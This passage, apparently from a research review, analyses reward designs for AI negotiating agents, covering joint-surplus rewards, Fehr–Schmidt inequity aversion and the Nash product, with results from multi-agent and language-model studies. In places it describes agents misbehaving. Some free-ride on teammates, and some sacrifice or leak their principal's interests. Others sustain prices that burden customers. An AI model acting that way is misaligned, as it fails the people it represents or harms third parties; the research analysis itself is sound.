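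Rewarding the sum does not protect the principal's reservation value either. If the buyer paid 250 for the good, it would lose 50 and the seller would gain 150, which still adds up to 100. A designer would need a separate rule against such deals. The sum does discourage trades that produce a total loss. If the buyer values the good at only 90, every sale has a total gain of −10, so no deal is better.

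Price does affect the sum when it changes the chance of a deal, and then the agent has a reason to give everything away. Take again the seller who names a single price without knowing the buyer's limit. The best price depends on β, the weight on the buyer's gain, as follows (with α = 1 and gains averaged over all buyers, including those who refuse):

| Weight on the buyer's gain | Best price | Buyers who accept | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
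|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 67% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A fully prosocial seller prices the good at cost, so every worthwhile sale goes through but the seller makes no profit. A counterpart can also extract concessions by threatening to walk away, because a concession that saves the deal doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

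With a weight of 0.5, the seller gives up 2.8 and the buyer gains 9.7, which looks like a good compromise as long as the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit. If the seller knows that the limit is 200, each extra unit of price adds 1 to its reward and subtracts only 0.5, so it will again ask for 200. When both limits are known, a weight below 1 favours the highest price the buyer would accept, and a weight above 1 favours the lowest price the seller would accept. A weight of exactly 1 makes every price that both would accept equally good, so no weight makes 150 the single best price.

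Designers can keep the price relevant to an agent by rewarding its own profit as well as the joint outcome. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) does this in a game where two players each demand part of a pot of money without seeing the other's demand, and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the pot. The reward combines the player's own profit with a weighted term for how fully the two players use the game's potential. This encourages the agent to avoid waste while still seeking a larger share. The weight determines how strongly each goal counts, and the designer has to justify it on other grounds.

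### Rewarding an agent for its partner's moves

A shared reward also makes it harder to tell which agent's behaviour produced a good result, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Suppose an agent honestly states its values in four practice games. In two, its partner responds with a good proposal, and in the other two the partner blunders and the total is low. Training will strengthen the agent's messages from the good games and weaken nearly identical messages from the bad ones. These errors tend to cancel out over many games, but learning takes longer. An agent's own payoff also depends on what its partner does, but the sum adds the variation in the partner's payoff, much of which the agent may be unable to influence.

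A second risk is free-riding, since an agent can collect the shared reward while its partner does the work. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes such "lazy agents" as a persistent problem, both in older systems and in teams of language models. It remains common because many training methods give every team member the same reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that one of these methods, a multi-agent version of GRPO, does not directly address free-riding.

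One remedy is to estimate what each agent contributed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares the team's result with and without each agent. In tests where one model reasoned about a mathematics problem and another solved it, this often improved performance, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

The method would not work well for bargaining, because there is no deal if either party is removed. In the sale above, each agent would therefore get credit for the full 100. The Shapley value, another standard method, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined the team. It would give each party to the sale 50, however well or badly either had negotiated.

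Assigning credit to individual messages makes more sense. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) does this for teams of language models by restarting a run at a chosen point, trying a different continuation and comparing the outcomes. A developer could use the same technique to measure how much a sentence such as "I don't need the books" added to the total. The developer would need to rerun the counterpart many times, which is easy in training but not with a real customer.

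## Penalising unequal outcomes

An agent rewarded on the sum of both sides' gains is indifferent between a price of 110 and a price of 190. A penalty for unequal gains can remove that indifference, because the agent then scores highest when the two sides do equally well. The standard formula comes from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed it to explain why people share generously in some experiments and behave selfishly in others. For two players, it is

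U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

where x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's. The weight α sets the penalty for getting less than the other player, and β sets the penalty for getting more. Researchers often call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, since most people mind being behind more than being ahead. A selfish player has α = β = 0. The fair agents that Chawla and colleagues trained had α = β = 0.75.

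### What the two weights do

Suppose one player proposes how to divide one unit of surplus, and the other can accept the share *s* on offer or refuse it, which leaves both with nothing. Economists call this the ultimatum game. If *s* is less than half, the responder is behind by (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below

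α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 1 this threshold is one third, and with α = 5 it is 5/11, or about 0.45. It gets closer to one half as α grows but never reaches it.

Suppose an agent can divide the unit however it likes and the other agent cannot refuse. If it keeps a share *k* of at least half, it gets 2*k* − 1 more than the other agent, and its utility is *k* − β(2*k* − 1), which equals β + (1 − 2β)*k*. When β is below one half, this rises with *k*, so the agent keeps everything. When β is above one half, it falls with *k*, so the agent gives half away. The threshold is one half because handing over a dollar costs the giver one dollar but narrows the gap by two.

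This makes β work like a switch. In the sale with limits of 100 and 200, a seller's agent with β = 0.4 will ask for 200 if it knows that the buyer will accept, while one with β = 0.6 will ask for 150. A designer can't get a slightly generous agent by choosing a slightly higher β. The buyer's α, however, can lower the first seller's price. A buyer with α = 1 rejects less than a third of the surplus, so the seller has to come down to about 167.

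Most people seem to have a β below the switching point. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found a mean α of 0.467 and a mean β of 0.331. Someone with those weights would refuse offers below about 24 per cent of the surplus but would not give half away unprompted. Yet in the ultimatum experiments that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, roughly 60 to 80 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the total, and only 3 per cent were below 20 per cent. On their account, a proposer with a low β makes high offers because the responder might refuse lower ones.

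Competition can take away this power to refuse. Fehr and Schmidt proved that if several proposers compete for one responder, who can only take or refuse the highest offer, the responder ends up with the whole surplus whatever the players' α and β. A proposer who loses ends up behind anyway, and so does better by outbidding the others. In an experiment with nine proposers, run in four countries, offers reached this level after five or six rounds. An inequity-averse agent selling in a crowded market may therefore charge the same prices as a selfish one.

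Envy can also make an agent destroy value. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other player more than (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $2 for α = 1 and $1.25 for α = 4. Such a player may turn down a deal that is better for both sides. In the 2017 game in which a program finished with 10 points and a human with 6, a human with α = 1 would have valued the result at 6 − 4 = 2 and preferred a deal worth 5 points to each. Guilt doesn't cause this problem when β is below 1, because an agent then never gains by throwing away its own points to reduce its lead.

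### Games played over time

The formula scores a single division. In a longer game, players receive rewards at different moments, so comparing their latest rewards would show little about who is doing better. To solve this, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) gave each player a running score in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. At each step, the old score shrinks by a fixed factor and the new reward is added to it. With a factor of 0.9, for example, a player that eats one apple, worth 1, in each of three steps has running scores of 1, 1.9 and 2.71. If it then eats nothing, its score drops to 2.44. Each player's reward is what it has just earned, minus penalties for the gaps between its running score and the other players' scores.

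Hughes and colleagues argue that these penalties act as an "early warning system". In their games, selfish behaviour is rewarded immediately but harms the group much later. A learning algorithm has trouble connecting an apple eaten now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, because so much else happens in between. The guilt penalty applies as soon as an agent gets ahead, so the agent can learn restraint without working out the long-term harm. Envy can have a similar effect indirectly, by penalising an agent as soon as it falls behind. If that agent can punish the one ahead, it learns to do so at the right moment.

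They tested this explanation by delaying the penalty, which removed its benefit. The timing of the signal was therefore essential.

### Cleaning a river and sharing an orchard

The experiments used groups of five agents, each a small neural network that moved around a grid and earned a reward of 1 for every apple it ate. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river away from the orchard, and clearing waste earns no reward. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch never recovers once the agents have eaten every apple in it. In both games, an agent could also fine another, which took 1 from its own reward and 50 from the target's.

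The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β can matter despite being far below the threshold of one half, because an apple stays in the running score for many steps and the agent incurs the penalty at each step. For the same reason, the α of 5 is not directly comparable with the human average of 0.467.

Guilt, an aversion to being ahead of others, worked well in *Cleanup*. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many more apples. Cleaning was the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt penalty, since it produced apples for the others to eat. But guilt only worked when most of the group had it. Envy did not help, because fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

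In *Harvest* the pattern was reversed. Guilt in all five agents brought only a small improvement, because the arrangement of apples changed quickly and made the guilt penalty a noisy guide to whether an agent was overharvesting. Envy worked much better, and a single agent averse to being behind was enough. That agent fined the others when they took too much, and they learned to leave apples to grow back.

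However, each fine destroyed 51 apples' worth of reward. Even a little envy can justify one. In a two-player game, an agent that is far enough behind gains from fining the other whenever α is above 1/49, because it loses 1 to close the gap by 49. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient and write that "huge amounts of collective resource are lost to fines". The group still did better than selfish agents, which exhausted the orchard. The fines worked as a threat because the others changed their behaviour to avoid being fined again.

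The guilty agents in *Cleanup* avoided these losses, but Hughes and colleagues call them "quite exploitable", citing the need for a whole group of them. A selfish agent in such a group can stay in the orchard and eat while the others clean.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, compared several rewards in the same two games, with pairs of agents instead of groups of five. They made *Cleanup* harder by making half of all cleaning attempts fail. The table gives the pair's total reward per step and, for *Cleanup*, a measure of equality that is 1 when both agents earn the same and 0 when one earns everything.

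| Reward | Total in *Cleanup* | Equality in *Cleanup* | Total in *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Average of both payoffs | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Combined altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

When the reward was the average of both payoffs, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. Inequity-averse pairs shared the apples much more evenly, but they cleaned no more than selfish pairs, so there were few apples to share. In *Harvest*, inequity-averse pairs did worse than selfish pairs.

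The best reward gave the partner's payoff 70 per cent of the weight and also favoured even outcomes. A setting in its formula moves it from a weighted sum towards a weighted product, a relative of the Nash product. Part of this reward's advantage may come from using expected future rewards instead of past ones, and Wei and colleagues had also searched for its best settings. When they varied the weight and the fairness preference separately in *Cleanup*, more weight on the partner's payoff led to more cleaning, while a stronger preference for fairness spread the work and the apples more evenly. A bargaining agent may similarly need one term that rewards finding the valuable swap and another that determines how to share the gain.

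### Differences from bargaining

These games involve shared resources, but no offers or contracts. An agent can take apples without anyone's consent, whereas a negotiator gets nothing unless the counterpart agrees. Punishment also requires far less sacrifice in the apple games. A negotiator usually punishes a bad offer by refusing it, so a negotiator who turns down 30 out of 100 loses 30 and the counterpart loses 70. The success of a single envious agent in *Harvest* depended on a fine that took 50 times as much from the target as from the agent.

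Hughes and colleagues also ran simpler games that come closer to dividing a surplus. Two agents were in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one game, the first agent had all the apples and could send any it had not yet eaten to the second. Guilty agents often did so, although it could only reduce their own payoff. In another, the second agent had half as many apples as the first and could destroy the first agent's remaining apples. Envious agents did this even though they gained nothing. Selfish agents never pressed the button in either game.

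A more basic difference is that every agent in the apple games could see everyone's running score, whereas the parties in most negotiations keep their valuations private. Suppose a seller's fair-minded agent, with a β above one half, asks the buyer what the good is worth. The buyer values it at 200 but answers 160. The agent then proposes 130, which appears to give each side 30, but the buyer would actually gain 70.

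Even with full information, somebody has to decide what equality means. Fehr and Schmidt used equal payoffs as their reference point because participants enter a laboratory as equals and are assigned their roles at random. Outside the laboratory, they write, the reference point comes from complicated social comparisons. A small supplier and a supermarket chain do not start out as equals, and it isn't obvious that their contract should give them equal profits. When the parties are not dividing money, their gains may not even be comparable. Doubling one player's point values for books and hats leaves that player's preferences unchanged but changes which deals count as equal under the formula. The Nash product avoids this scaling problem because doubling one side's gains doubles the score of every deal and leaves their ranking the same.

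Some early experiments did apply inequity aversion to bargaining. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, argued that agents bargaining on behalf of people may fail if they do not behave as people expect. According to a summary of that work in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2014), up to 100 agents using the Fehr–Schmidt utility reached and kept agreements on terms similar to those that people choose. But these were very simple learners that adjusted a numerical demand and did not converse. If the demands a learner tried all failed, the algorithm also nudged proposers to offer more and responders to accept less, which favours agreement whatever the utility function.

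The experiment by Chawla and colleagues is still the closest test with real conversations. Their fair agents scored nearly the same as their human partners, as the formula predicts for a β of 0.75, but so did one of the selfish agents.

### Recent attempts to build in fairness

Designers usually choose α and β by trial and error. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead tries to derive a guilt weight from human data. It uses the choices and happiness ratings, but not the brain images, of 40 volunteers who were scanned while choosing between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery. Some choices also had consequences for a partner, and the volunteers rated their happiness every few trials. A partner's bad result lowered a volunteer's happiness by 1.118 points more when the volunteer had made the choice than when the partner had chosen, and the paper uses this number as the guilt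 weight.

They then trained pairs of small networks on a similar lottery. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payment, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall. The penalty depends on the partner's bad luck, not on whether the agent is ahead of its partner. These agents chose the safe payment 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4 per cent. Agents with a weight of 1 chose it 39.8 per cent of the time, and selfish agents 10.1 per cent.

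The close match is weak evidence for the method. The standard error of the guilt estimate was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are consistent with no guilt. The units also differ, since the estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome but the reward applies it to units of payment. Each condition had only one training run, and the task involved no negotiation.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model to negotiate using the Fehr–Schmidt formula as the reward, but researchers have used the formula to describe how existing models behave. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the ultimatum game to estimate α from the lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time, and β from the average offer that the model makes. A model that starts accepting offers at 30 per cent would have an α of 0.75.

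Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, made similar estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model several generations behind the current ones. Across three kinds of game, its choices fitted an α of 0.04 and a β of 0.61, compared with 0.16 and 0.24 for people in the same games. It behaved as if it had almost no aversion to being behind but a strong aversion to being ahead, which is a poor combination for an agent meant to represent one side. By contrast, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini played almost entirely selfishly.

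Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each example gave a set of payoffs, a line of reasoning and the best choice under a chosen utility function. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The "moral" version gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and to what it would get if the other player followed the same strategy, an idea taken from Kant's ethics. Neither function penalised inequality, so the experiment provides little evidence about inequity aversion, but it tests whether a language model can learn a utility function from examples and apply it elsewhere.

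It did so only partly. In the prisoner's dilemma, both versions changed in the intended direction, and the rational one no longer cooperated when the other player had cooperated. The estimated β fell from 0.61 to 0.22 for the rational version and to 0.44 for the moral one, but the target for both was 0.

In the ultimatum game, both versions always proposed an equal split. This could be sensible for the rational version, which predicted that other players would refuse unequal offers at least half the time. But although it was trained to be selfish, it also refused every offer of 15 points out of 100, when refusing left it with only 10. It accepted 25 points in 24 per cent of cases and 30 points in 96 per cent. A player with an α between 0.3 and 0.5 would start accepting at about that point, yet the estimate of α across all the games was close to zero. So the model had not learned a single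 utility function for all the games.

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. When the instructions emphasised long-run profit, all the pairs charged more than 1.47, with the untuned GPT-4o pair charging the most and the moral pair the least. When the instructions encouraged undercutting, the moral pair often went below 1.47, though there were only three runs in each condition. These low prices don't fit the moral pair's utility function. Two sellers earn more if both charge above 1.47, so an agent that considers what would happen if its rival did the same should lean towards higher prices.

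The pricing game also affects customers, whom the two-player formula leaves out. An agent penalised for earning more than a rival has less reason to undercut it, so the two sellers can share their profits equally while their customers pay more.

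## Rewarding the product of both sides' gains

The Nash product multiplies what the two parties gain over the disagreement point. If u_A and u_B are their payoffs from a deal, and d_A and d_B are their payoffs without one, the score is

N = (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

In the sale with limits of 100 and 200, a price of *p* scores (*p* − 100)(200 − *p*). The score is 900 at a price of 110, 2,500 at 150 and 900 again at 190. The two gains always add up to 100, so their product is largest when they are equal, and the highest score is at 150.

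If a second shop sells the same good for 160, the buyer's gain over no deal is only 160 − *p*, and the best price falls to 130. Each side then gains 30. The best price therefore depends heavily on the disagreement point, which a party may be able to move, for instance by threatening to make failure worse for the other side.

The product differs from both the sum and the inequity penalty when the total depends on the deal. Suppose an agent can reach any of three deals:

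| Deal | Agent's gain | Counterpart's gain | Sum | Agent's gain minus 0.75 × gap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 1,600 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 90 | 37.5 | 1,800 |
| C | 80 | 15 | 95 | 31.25 | 1,200 |

Option C has the highest sum, A has the highest inequity-averse score, and B has the highest product. Moving from A to B multiplies the agent's gain by 1.5 and the counterpart's by 0.75, so the product rises by 12.5%. Moving from B to C multiplies the agent's gain by 1.33 and the counterpart's by 0.5, so the product falls by about a third.

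Since only these ratios count, B would still have the highest product if someone recorded the counterpart's gains in units half the size, doubling the numbers to 80, 60 and 30. But A and B would tie on the sum, and the inequity-averse agent would switch from A to B.

### Nash's four conditions

The mathematician John Nash arrived at the product in 1950 by asking what conditions a reasonable rule for choosing a deal should meet. He proposed four:

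- Efficiency: the rule always chooses a Pareto-optimal deal.
- Symmetry: if the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of one party's payoffs does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the rule would not have chosen does not change its choice. For example, a legal price cap of 170 would leave the answer in the sale at 150.

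Nash proved that only the product meets all four conditions. The proof assumes that the parties can compromise between any two deals, by paying money or tossing a coin. It starts with the deal that has the highest product, and rescales each party's payoffs so that this deal is worth 1 to each party and failing to agree is worth 0. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a compromise slightly closer to it than (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but the highest available product is 1.

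Next, we imagine a larger problem that includes every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less. The parties' positions in it are interchangeable, so by efficiency and symmetry its solution is (1, 1). The real problem has fewer options but still includes (1, 1), so by the independence condition it has the same solution. Scale invariance then lets us restore the original units. The independence condition is the most disputed of the four, and some rival standards drop it.

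Selfish bargainers can also reach this split. Suppose the two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal shrinks the surplus to a fraction δ of its previous size. A proposer who keeps a share *x* has to leave the other side as much as it could get by refusing and making the next offer, so 1 − *x* = δ*x*, and *x* = 1/(1 + δ). In the sale, the first proposer gets 52.6 of the 100 if δ is 0.9, and 50.3 if δ is 0.99. The split approaches equality as δ approaches 1, and Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, cite this convergence as a second foundation for Nash's solution. The convergence depends on both sides being rational and very patient, which a designer cannot count on.

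### The product as a training signal

In the earlier example, three of the four practice negotiations ended in deals at 190, 150 and 130, and the fourth ended without a deal. Dividing each product by 2,500, the highest possible, gives rewards of 0.36, 1, 0.84 and 0, which average 0.55. The update makes the agent more likely to send the messages that led to 150 and, to a lesser extent, those that led to 130. It makes the messages from the other two negotiations less likely. If a buyer's agent had been rewarded on its own payoff, the update would have favored the messages that led to 130 most.

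Researchers often work with the logarithm of the product, which has its peak at the same deal:

log N = log(A's gain) + log(B's gain)

An extra dollar for a party whose gain is *g* adds about 1/*g* to this score. At gains of 80 and 20, a dollar adds 1/80 if it goes to the richer side and 1/20, four times as much, if it goes to the poorer side. An agent with this reward would give the poorer side a dollar even if that cost the richer side $3.80, and even if the richer side were the agent's own principal.

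The product and its logarithm both cause problems when either side gains little or nothing. The logarithm falls without limit as either gain approaches zero, so one deal that is nearly worthless to one side can dominate a whole batch of training data. The plain product is 0 if the buyer gains nothing, however much the seller gains, so a sale at 200 earns the same reward as no sale. A method such as GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so it learns nothing from a group made up of failures and completely one-sided deals. In *Learning to Negotiate*, which used a different reward, about 25 per cent of the training samples gave no signal because every attempt in their group had received the same score.

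Two losses also multiply to a positive number. If the buyer values the good at 90 and the seller's cost is 100, a sale at 95 costs each of them 5, and (−5) × (−5) = 25. Unless the reward code rules this out, the agent learns to prefer a deal that hurts both sides to no deal. In the market that Bergemann and colleagues simulated, roughly a third of the scenarios had no price acceptable to both sides, so an agent trained without that safeguard could make many harmful deals.

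*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgenticPay, a negotiation benchmark whose scoring rule fixes most of these faults. The rule divides each side's gain by the largest total gain possible and counts a deal as valid only if neither side loses. A valid deal in the first round scores 10 points for agreement, 10 for efficiency and up to 80 for the product of the two shares, and each further round takes off 1 per cent. Even a completely one-sided deal in the first round therefore scores 20, while a failed negotiation scores −2.6. The benchmark uses the rule to grade models, but a developer could use it as a reward.

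### One deal or many

Suppose an agent makes two deals. One gives its principal 1 and the counterpart 0, and the other gives the principal 0 and the counterpart 1. The product of the two payoffs is 0 in each deal, so the average product is 0. But each side's average payoff is 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25. An agent trained on the average of the products would avoid both deals, while one trained on the product of the averages could learn to alternate between them.

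*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) recommends scoring each outcome before averaging if the user's benefit comes from a single run, and averaging the outcomes before scoring if it comes from many runs. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives an example of the single-run case, a medical treatment with side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome rather than the average.

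A shop's agent that meets a new customer each time is in a similar position, since a bargain for tomorrow's customer does not compensate the one it overcharged today. Its designer should score each deal separately. A supplier and a retailer that deal with each other every week can take turns getting the better deal, so the product of their average gains suits them better. Using average gains also makes sense when the parties cannot divide an item. In the game with three books, three hats and a ball, the best product from a single split is 7 × 6 = 42, whoever gets the ball. Tossing a coin for the ball gives each player 6.5 on average, which raises the product of their average gains to 42.25.

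A designer who wants to reward the product of both sides' average gains cannot compute it from one negotiation. One solution is to track both averages during training and reward each deal with a weighted sum of the two sides' gains, weighting each side's gain by the other's average. If the averages are 80 and 20, the weights are 20 and 80. This is a joint-surplus reward whose weights change during training to favour whichever side has gained less on average.

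Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) proved in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the expected Nash product, which scores each outcome separately, is computationally intractable, even approximately and even in problems simple enough to write out as a table. Their result concerns agents that collect payoffs over many steps, where the value of the next gain depends on what each side has already received. A single negotiation pays out only at the end, so a training program can treat the product like any other final score.

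### Nash bargaining in the choice of opponents

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest test of the Nash product in bargaining, and it used small networks. It used the product both to choose an agent's practice opponents and to score the agent's possible moves.

To prepare agents for unfamiliar opponents, the researchers built a population of strategies, starting with one simple strategy for each player. In each round, they played the existing strategies against one another and recorded the average payoffs in a table. They used the table to choose a mix of strategies as opponents, trained a new strategy to do as well as it could against that mix, and added it to the population.

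Designers often choose an equilibrium mix of strategies, in which no player would gain by switching. Li and colleagues also tried the mix with the highest Nash product of expected payoffs. They found it by increasing the logarithm of the product step by step, since the logarithm has no lower peaks where the search could get stuck. Their proof that this works assumes that every deal is better than no deal by some minimum amount, and the guarantee weakens as that amount shrinks.

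Choosing opponents this way changes only what the agent practises against, here a combination of strategies that is efficient and fairly balanced. It does not reward the agent for fairness. The new strategy can still be rewarded for its own payoff, and it will then learn to take 90 of 100 if an opponent lets it. Under a product reward, that deal would score 900, compared with 2,500 for an even split.

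Li and colleagues tested this in Colored Trails, a board game in which two players each propose a swap of coloured chips to a third, who can accept one proposal or neither. They compared many ways of choosing opponents. The best used the Nash product, and its outcomes were 3 points closer to the Pareto frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, than those of the next best. Methods based on Nash bargaining took five of the top six places.

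### Nash bargaining in the choice of moves

Li and colleagues added a search to agents that played the game with books, hats and balls by exchanging offers without chatting. Before each move, the agent ran 300 simulations of how the game might continue. One network estimated the counterpart's hidden point values, and another estimated how promising each position was. After each simulation, the program scored the moves that had led to the result, using either the agent's own payoff, an inequity-averse payoff, the sum of both payoffs or their Nash product. With the Nash product, the agent plans towards deals that are good for both sides, which is close to rewarding the product directly.

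The researchers trained more than 100 agents with different combinations of scores and opponents, ran a tournament among them and picked five to play against people. Two of the five were the most cooperative and the fairest in the tournament, and both used the Nash product in their search. Two others were highly competitive. The fifth used no search and had learned by playing against itself for its own payoff.

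The participants came from Prolific and earned extra money for each point, so a bad deal cost them something. In all, 129 people played 547 games against the agents, with these average results:

| Agent | Score used in training or search | Agent's points | Human's points | Average of both | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Own payoff | 6.50 | 5.86 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | Inequity-averse payoff | 5.49 | 5.14 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
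| Competitive 2 | Own payoff | 5.54 | 6.00 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | Nash product | 6.17 | 6.71 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair | Nash product | 5.98 | 7.39 | 6.69 | 44.2 |

People averaged 6.93 points each when they played one another. Li and colleagues called only the results of games with the Fair agent comparable to this. The Fair agent scored half a point less than the self-play agent, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so it isn't clear that its principal would have lost anything.

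The "Fair" agent was less fair than its name suggests, because its human partners scored 1.4 points more than it did, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The last column is the product of the two average scores (7.39 × 5.98 is about 44.2), so it does not show how individual games went. Lopsided games that favoured each side in turn would not lower it. By the same calculation, people playing one another would score about 48.

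Neither of the two agents that used the product in their search trained against opponents chosen by Nash bargaining. The Cooperative agent practised against an even mix of the whole population, and the Fair agent against a type of equilibrium mix. The results with people are therefore evidence about scoring moves by the product, but not about choosing opponents by it. They are also not a controlled comparison of scores, because Li and colleagues picked these agents for how they had behaved in the tournament. Still, the agent ranked most cooperative used the product, and the ranking included agents that used the sum, which counts in the product's favour. An inequity-averse score produced one of the most competitive agents, so a reward's name can be a poor guide to how an agent behaves.

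The tournament also shows how these agents fared against each other. Each number is the average score of the agent in that row:

| Agent | Against Self-play | Against Competitive 1 | Against Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 4.85 | 4.98 | 7.05 |
| Competitive 1 | 3.75 | 4.97 | 7.19 |
| Cooperative | 5.63 | 4.43 | 6.67 |

Two Cooperative agents scored 6.67 each, far more than two copies of either of the other agents. Even a selfish principal facing the self-play agent would have done better with the Cooperative agent, which scored 5.63, than with a second self-play agent, which scored 4.85, because two stubborn agents wasted so much that giving way produced a higher score. Against Competitive 1, though, the Cooperative agent scored only 4.43, and a principal would have done better with Competitive 1. Both of the tougher agents also scored more than 6.67 against the Cooperative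 agent, so each principal has some temptation to send a tougher negotiator.

### Fair splits from selfish training

Agents can arrive at fair divisions without a fairness term in their reward, if their bargaining positions favor such divisions. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a weight and a reward equal to its own share of a prize. A team could win the prize if its combined weight passed a threshold. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the prize among its members. The game ended if all of them accepted; otherwise, the next round began with a new random proposer.

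The trained agents outperformed hand-written bots based on game theory, and their average winnings closely matched the Shapley value, a measure of average contribution used as a standard of fairness in cooperative game theory. Bachrach and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50. Any two parties can form a government, so all three have the same Shapley value of one third, including the party with 2 seats.

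The Shapley value agrees with the Nash product in a simple sale, but it also reflects each party's alternatives, so a "fair" division can be very uneven. If two identical buyers compete for the seller's one good, the seller's Shapley value is two thirds of the surplus and each buyer's is a sixth. Selfish training matched a standard that rewards bargaining power, which may not satisfy someone who started with little of it.

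A designer can also use a fair deal as a benchmark in the reward while still rewarding the agent only for its own side's result. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with SocialRL, a training method described in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They wanted to correct helpful language models' tendency to reveal their principal's private information and give in at the first resistance. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six kinds of negotiation and scheduling tasks.

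In the game with books, hats and balls, their yardstick is the most an agent could get from a deal that is Pareto-optimal and envy-free, meaning that neither player would rather have the other's items. For the program in the earlier example this is 7 points out of 10, from taking the three hats and the ball. If *z* is the agent's own score and *m* is the yardstick, both as fractions of the maximum, the reward follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at *z* = *m*. With *m* = 0.7, the formula gives:

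| Agent's points | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The reward keeps rising beyond the fair deal and is highest when the agent takes everything, which gives a Nash product of 0. The yardstick adjusts for difficulty but does not make the agent fair. The adjustment is needed because 6 points may be an excellent result if both players want the same items and a poor one if they want different things. For price negotiations, Hua and colleagues used the agent's share of the bargaining range.

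This training made the models better advocates. The average score across the six tasks rose from 0.389 for the untrained model to 0.619 for models trained on each task. That is about the same as GPT-5.1 but below GPT-5.5, which scored 0.708. The share of buyers who opened with an offer below their target price rose from 3 to 78 per cent.

### Language models and the product

General-purpose language models seldom reach deals that would score well on the Nash product. In AgenticPay, models negotiated over 160 tasks, such as renting a flat or ordering food. Terms other than price, such as the length of a lease, left room for trades that helped both sides. The same model played every buyer and seller, and each side kept its preferences private.

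The models almost always reached an agreement, but each model's average agreement captured only 57 to 67 per cent of the possible joint surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5 percentage points of the efficient frontier in 21.2 per cent of cases, more often than any other model, but only 8.5 per cent of its results were both efficient and fair. GPT-5.4 came that close in 14.5 per cent of cases, and 8.1 per cent of its results were both efficient and fair. The highest rate of efficient and fair results for any model was 8.9 per cent.

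Liu, Gu and colleagues used a lenient test of fairness, requiring the product of the two shares to be at least 0.20. An even split of the full surplus gives 0.25, and a 72 to 28 split would still pass. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which nobody had trained for the task, so the figures don't show how much training on the product would help.

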